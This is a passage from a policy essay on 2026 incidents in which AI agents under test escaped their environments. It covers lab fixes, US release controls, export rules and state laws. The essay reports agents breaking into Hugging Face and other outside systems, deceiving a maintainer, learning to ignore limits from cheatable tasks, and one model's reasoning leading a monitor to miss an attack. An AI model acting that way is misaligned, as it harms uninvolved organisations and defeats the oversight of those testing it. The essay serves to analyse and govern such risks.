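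In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they may do it less often to a real company.

None of this shows that security tasks in particular are to blame. The first signs at OpenAI came from agents working on a spreadsheet and looking for a missing protein file, both tasks they could not complete as intended. Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on security tasks, still misbehaved in the simulated copy. Broken and cheatable tasks of any kind seem able to teach a model to ignore limits, and hacking skill from any source makes that habit dangerous to outsiders. So the training explanation accounts better for why the agents tried, and leaving out cyber training would not be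 enough to prevent such attempts. Better isolation remains the quickest way to reduce the damage. Anthropic found no single cause in its own training, and it is unknown how much of this conduct came from rewarded cheating.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The company is adding separate layers of isolation around risky tests, and it now monitors the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also making wider use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

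Anthropic paused its cyber tests, then resumed them with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape. It has asked outside testers to keep tests offline by default, to monitor them as they run, and to confirm that every task has a solution. Limits should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is building monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

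Most of these measures do not make the test less accurate. A model told which systems are off limits can still show its full skill on the others. Two of the measures have drawbacks. Testing a model offline may understate the danger, because real attackers have the internet. The requirement to show that a task is solvable is hardest to meet for the tasks that would best reveal a new level of skill.

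Monitoring is also an uncertain safeguard. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it had improved them using what it learned from this incident. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 record, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the attack.

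On 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies called for stronger defences. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories warn that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months and that defenders have "a limited window" to prepare. They want leaders to treat defence as an immediate priority and fix existing weaknesses, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). The advice is sound, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. But two of the leading signatories had just disclosed break-ins by their own models, and better preparation by potential victims, such as hospitals, does not remove the need for safer tests.

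### Duties to the people outside the test

Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive. At a minimum, a laboratory must keep its tests away from such people. It must also check for harm afterwards, since victims may never find out on their own, tell them quickly what happened, and help with repairs. To do this, it needs full records of every run. Without such records, Anthropic could not have told anyone in August about a break-in from January.

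The testers have been better at responding to incidents than at noticing them. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, helped to investigate, and gave the company access to its security models. Anthropic notified, or tried to notify, the first three organisations within three days of identifying the incidents. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind. All three published accounts that embarrassed them. They were slow to notice the incidents because nobody was watching the tests closely enough as they ran.

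The checks on this work are mostly internal or by invitation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, reviews its safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the findings. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, agreed seven questions with OpenAI, most of them similar to questions METR had already published. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model, and their remit excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the safeguards and OpenAI's own response. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

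Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets staff share confidential information. AISI also plans a METR review, so METR would examine all three cases. METR takes no payment for this work, although it accepted about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI for the investigation. It acknowledges that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

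METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A log would help most with near misses like those of May and June, which OpenAI's staff saw but did not connect. Someone outside the company would need access to the log, because the people who decided on 27 June to let the test continue would probably not have listed it among the most serious incidents.

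## Whether companies or governments should decide on release

Hugging Face and the other organisations that AI agents broke into during testing had no say in how the laboratories ran the tests. They also have no say in whether a model is released, although a criminal who misused it might attack them first. Until June 2026, American companies decided for themselves when a model was safe to sell. That month, the US government overrode Anthropic's decision to release a model, three days after the company had made it.

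### Why companies might decide better

Companies can act faster than governments. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. A 30-day review of one model would have taken more than half of that time. When researchers found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. An agency that has to propose a rule, hear objections and publish a final version usually needs months.

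Companies also know more about their models than governments do. Their engineers built the classifiers and know how much computing time a test needs to give a meaningful result. Governments have few people with this expertise and struggle to hire them, since Anthropic offers up to $850,000 a year for a red team researcher. Companies have sometimes held back models without any law requiring it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April and its new models in November.

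The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government can get enough warning about new models without controlling their release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already evaluates models before release by agreement with the companies. Laboratories could give it any model with significant new abilities a few weeks before release, without any new law. The institute fears that government control would create a "regulatory choke point" that would eventually become a political weapon, whatever its designers intended.

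The main objection to letting companies decide is that a company doesn't bear most of the harm its model might do. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion and cause an expected $2 billion of damage to hospitals, banks and others. If lawsuits and lost customers cost the company 5% of that damage, it would still gain $900 million, while society as a whole would lose $1 billion. A company might also be too cautious. If the same release also saved defenders $3 billion, none of which went to the company, society would gain $2 billion, but a company worried about its reputation might still hold the model back.

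If one company holds back a model, its rivals can still release theirs. Technical knowledge also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test run continue.

### Why governments might decide better

A government can weigh damage to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. It can apply one rule to every company, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. It also knows things companies don't, such as what foreign hackers are attempting and which power or water systems would fail first. If it decides badly, courts can overrule it, legislators can question its officials and voters can replace them.

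Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", and that the process for doing so should be set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The opposing worry is that governments would abuse this power. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank Center for American Progress and written by its head of technology policy, Adam Conner, gives a hypothetical example. Officials who choose in secret who gets early access could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. A national government also answers only to its own voters, so a hospital in Canada or Kenya that depends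 on an American model has no more influence over Washington than over Anthropic.

These arguments support different institutions more than they support one side. Accountability is a reason for public control only where officials must explain their decisions and someone can challenge those decisions. The events of June tested how far the US government met that condition.

### The executive order of 2 June

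President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. According to Lawfare, the White House had planned one twelve days earlier but cancelled it hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft at that time would have given the government access to new models for 90 days. Critics said this would slow American developers, and some feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

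The signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to a maximum of 30 days. It instructs officials to create a classified test of cyber capability and set a threshold for it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models cross the threshold. Developers of those models, called "covered frontier models", can then voluntarily give the government access before release and help it choose the trusted partners who will receive the model next. The same section rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

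The 30 days come before those partners get the model, not just before the public does. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, a full 30-day review would use up about a seventh of the partners' head start. The government could use the month to search its own systems, but Mozilla or a bank would have to wait.

Other parts of the order are meant to help defenders directly. Agencies must make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury, with the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA, must set up a clearinghouse that coordinates searches for flaws, checks the findings and decides which patches are most urgent.

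### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Over the previous weeks, it had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, for thousands of hours in total. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reported that Anthropic planned to give more users, including federal agencies, access to Mythos 5 over time.

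Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The government was concerned that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

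On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security problems.

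As its side of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, computing power for government research, and a part in the new clearinghouse.

The suspension took Mythos 5 away from defenders who had just received it. American partners that Commerce approved were without it for two weeks, and others for longer. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA had also lost access by 24 June. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so the export controls may not have been the only cause. The practical damage was probably limited, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and members of Project Glasswing could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. Nobody has published a case of an attack that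 succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos 5 in those weeks.

A government that learns of a possible bypass on a Friday may reasonably stop the model first and investigate afterwards. The decision's weakness was that nobody had settled beforehand what sort of bypass would justify stopping a model. Anthropic objected that a rule of withdrawing a model after any narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. A review might have involved the agencies that were about to lose a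 tool.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. The June bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic is right that weaker models already on sale could do the same things. Companies would be scoring their own failures on a scale they wrote, but a government could adopt the scale and do the scoring itself.

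### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking skill provides some factual basis for using the second power, but knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person in the world.

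The harder problem is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules require a "release" of technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 gets answers to questions without ever seeing the model's parameters. The Commerce Department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think Commerce lacks that power now.

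Commerce could reply that anyone with access to a model can copy its abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled programs, which the rules expressly exclude from this kind of control even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct their source code. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a laboratory might copy a model's skill more easily than an engineer could reconstruct a large program. The danger of distillation would still justify limits on bulk use by rival laboratories, but it is a poor reason to cut off an individual user, such as an accountant in Toronto.

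Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter annulled. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control that lists the technical features it is worried about. Every developer would then know what was restricted and could challenge the control before a launch.

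### Whether the system amounts to licensing

The June letter required a licence, meaning permission in advance, but only for two models and only for foreigners. The wider dispute is whether American companies now need the government's approval to release any leading model.

Conner argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In his account, the government set up a voluntary review and ten days later showed what it could do to a company that displeased it. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reported that OpenAI had said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Conner's think tank is on the left,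 but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary approval system.

The administration can point to the order's text, which says it does not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says a president could not make permits mandatory unless an existing or new law authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. No company is publicly known to have declined the review, released its model anyway and suffered for it. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the June letter, so its treatment doesn't show what happens to a company that refuses.

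Conner's argument about that summer is more convincing, because OpenAI wanted to launch but asked the government and waited before doing so. A company can need permission in practice even if no law requires it. It is harder to judge whether the arrangement has become a permanent system, because the government hasn't published its rules.

Officials showed companies a finished framework in early August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limited employee access. Officials asked for models close to their release form, so the review would mostly not cover the earlier period when OpenAI's research model escaped.

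Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling", Fortune (2026) reported. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, that outsiders therefore can't tell which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether a company that joins may still share its model with other governments. The last question matters in Europe, where the Commission confirmed, the day before Trump signed the order, an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land.

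Keeping the test secret is easier to justify, because developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold. That risk does not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal.

### What existing rules require

Several published rules already apply to these models, or soon will. None makes a company ask permission before release.

| Rule | Main duties that bear on cyber risk | Training | Internal testing and use | Release |
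|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the risk of "cyber offence"; report serious incidents | Risk checks at set points during development | Covered for models on their way to the EU market | Report to the EU's AI Office beforehand |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks; report critical incidents within 15 days | No limits on content | The plan must cover internal use | Publish a report on the model by the time of release |
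| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No limits on content | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No known limits on content | Audits could examine it | Audits check the company, not each release |

The European code is the most specific about hacking. It treats a model as a systemic risk if it would make large, sophisticated attacks much easier, for instance by finding flaws or writing exploits automatically. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. The Act also lets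 the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is close to the statutory power Anthropic says the US government should have. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so a research model that never leaves the laboratory may fall outside it.

California's law sets a much higher threshold. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It may not cover a criminal who has a model write an exploit and then runs the attack personally, although classifiers and verified access are mainly meant to stop this kind of misuse.

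The Hugging Face intrusion also fits California's definition of a critical incident poorly. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue either way on whether they had. A law written with hacking agents in mind would probably count any unauthorised entry into an outside system as a critical incident.

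New York's law, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, shortens the reporting deadline and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law adds the provision most useful for checking companies' claims, a yearly outside audit of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The state laws may not last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would create federal rules and temporarily override some state laws on AI, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June.

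### What a rule could regulate

| Object of the rule | What officials would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training content | The list of tasks a model practised | Models can become good at hacking without security tasks |
| Capability thresholds | Test scores with safeguards off | The right threshold changes as other models improve |
| User verification | How a company checks its customers | Small and foreign defenders may fail the checks |
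| Incident reporting | Logs and reports of harm or near misses | It comes after the event |
| Disclosure of flaws | What finders report, to whom and how fast | Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle |
| Open weights | Models before their makers publish them | Many of the makers are outside the country's reach |

Rules about training content would apply earliest, before a model exists to steal. A ban on training models to write exploits would probably do little, since Opus 5 wrote them well without, by Anthropic's account, any deliberate security training. Requiring developers to disclose the security tasks in a model's training would be less burdensome, and would give regulators the evidence they now lack on whether such a ban could work.

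Capability thresholds measure the danger more directly. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's classified test is the foundation a mandatory system would need, even though the order rejects such a system. But a threshold tied to the state of the art, like the one in the August framework, stops applying to a model once better ones appear, even if the model is as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but would soon cover dozens of companies, some of them small. Fortune (2026) reported in a later article that smaller laboratories are already unhappy because much of the industry cannot find out what the thresholds are.

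The June letter was in effect a rule about users based on nationality, which Anthropic had no quick way to check. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. The rule would have excluded a Canadian hospital's security staff and admitted an American criminal. A public verification standard could consider a user's employer, authority over the systems involved and past conduct. If every company accepted the same credential, a small hospital would need to apply only once.

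Incident reporting requires the least foresight, because officials don't have to predict which model will be dangerous. It would be most valuable if it covered near misses during training and testing, like those at OpenAI in May and June.

The planned clearinghouse comes closest to regulating how flaws are disclosed. Hundreds of defenders now search the same open-source code with similar models, so a shared record could spare maintainers repeated reports of the same flaw. It could also direct money and people to the most important patches. However, it would create a central list of unpatched flaws, which would be among the most attractive targets for any foreign intelligence service.

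National rules have the least effect on open-weight models. The August framework excludes these models, and nothing in it is meant to restrict them once released. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said, "China doesn't care about that." A strict rule for closed American models could push users towards open Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

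Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights may count as speech, which the Constitution protects from most advance restrictions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unsettled whether publishing weights counts as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system even so. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

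All of these rules depend on someone who can check compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain development as well as deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Those constraints would cover training and internal testing, where the worst incidents of 2026 began. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote to overrule it. That power could have stopped Fable 5 just as fast in June, but the government would have had to explain its decision within a fixed time.

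### When the regulator is also a customer

The NSA's position in the American system is awkward. Its director decides which models count as dangerous, but its staff have used Mythos 5 and its work includes breaking into foreign networks. The agency can therefore see a model that finds zero-days as both a threat to contain and an excellent tool.

An agency with early access to a new model, up to 30 days before the partners, could use it to search widely used software for flaws that nobody else knows about. It could then report the flaws so that the makers can fix them, or keep them for its own operations. The executive order calls for conditions on how the government uses a model during the review, but leaves those conditions to the unpublished framework. It also doesn't specify whether the NSA may withhold a flaw it learns of through the clearinghouse.

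The NSA has kept such a flaw secret before. For years it used a weakness in Microsoft Windows through an exploit known as EternalBlue, which unknown hackers published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread around the world, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Better models make it riskier to keep a flaw secret, since other people with similar tools are more likely to find it too.

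A government that wants a model for itself may also use its power over releases to get better terms. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the June export controls. But the administration that imposed them also wanted to use Anthropic's models, so the company had reason to wonder whether refusing the Pentagon's terms would lead to harsher treatment from regulators.

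Excluding the intelligence agencies from the review entirely would deprive it of much of the government's expertise. They know what a skilled attacker can already do, which a tester needs to know to judge how much a model adds. Britain accepts a similar overlap. The NCSC, which advises hospitals on defence, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

A civilian body such as CAISI could make the decision and take technical advice from the NSA. According to Lawfare, the order did the reverse and gave the review to the security establishment instead of the office that had previously run such tests. Congress could also require that flaws found during a review be reported to the software's makers by a fixed date, with a published count of any exceptions. State laws won't fill the gap, since California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.
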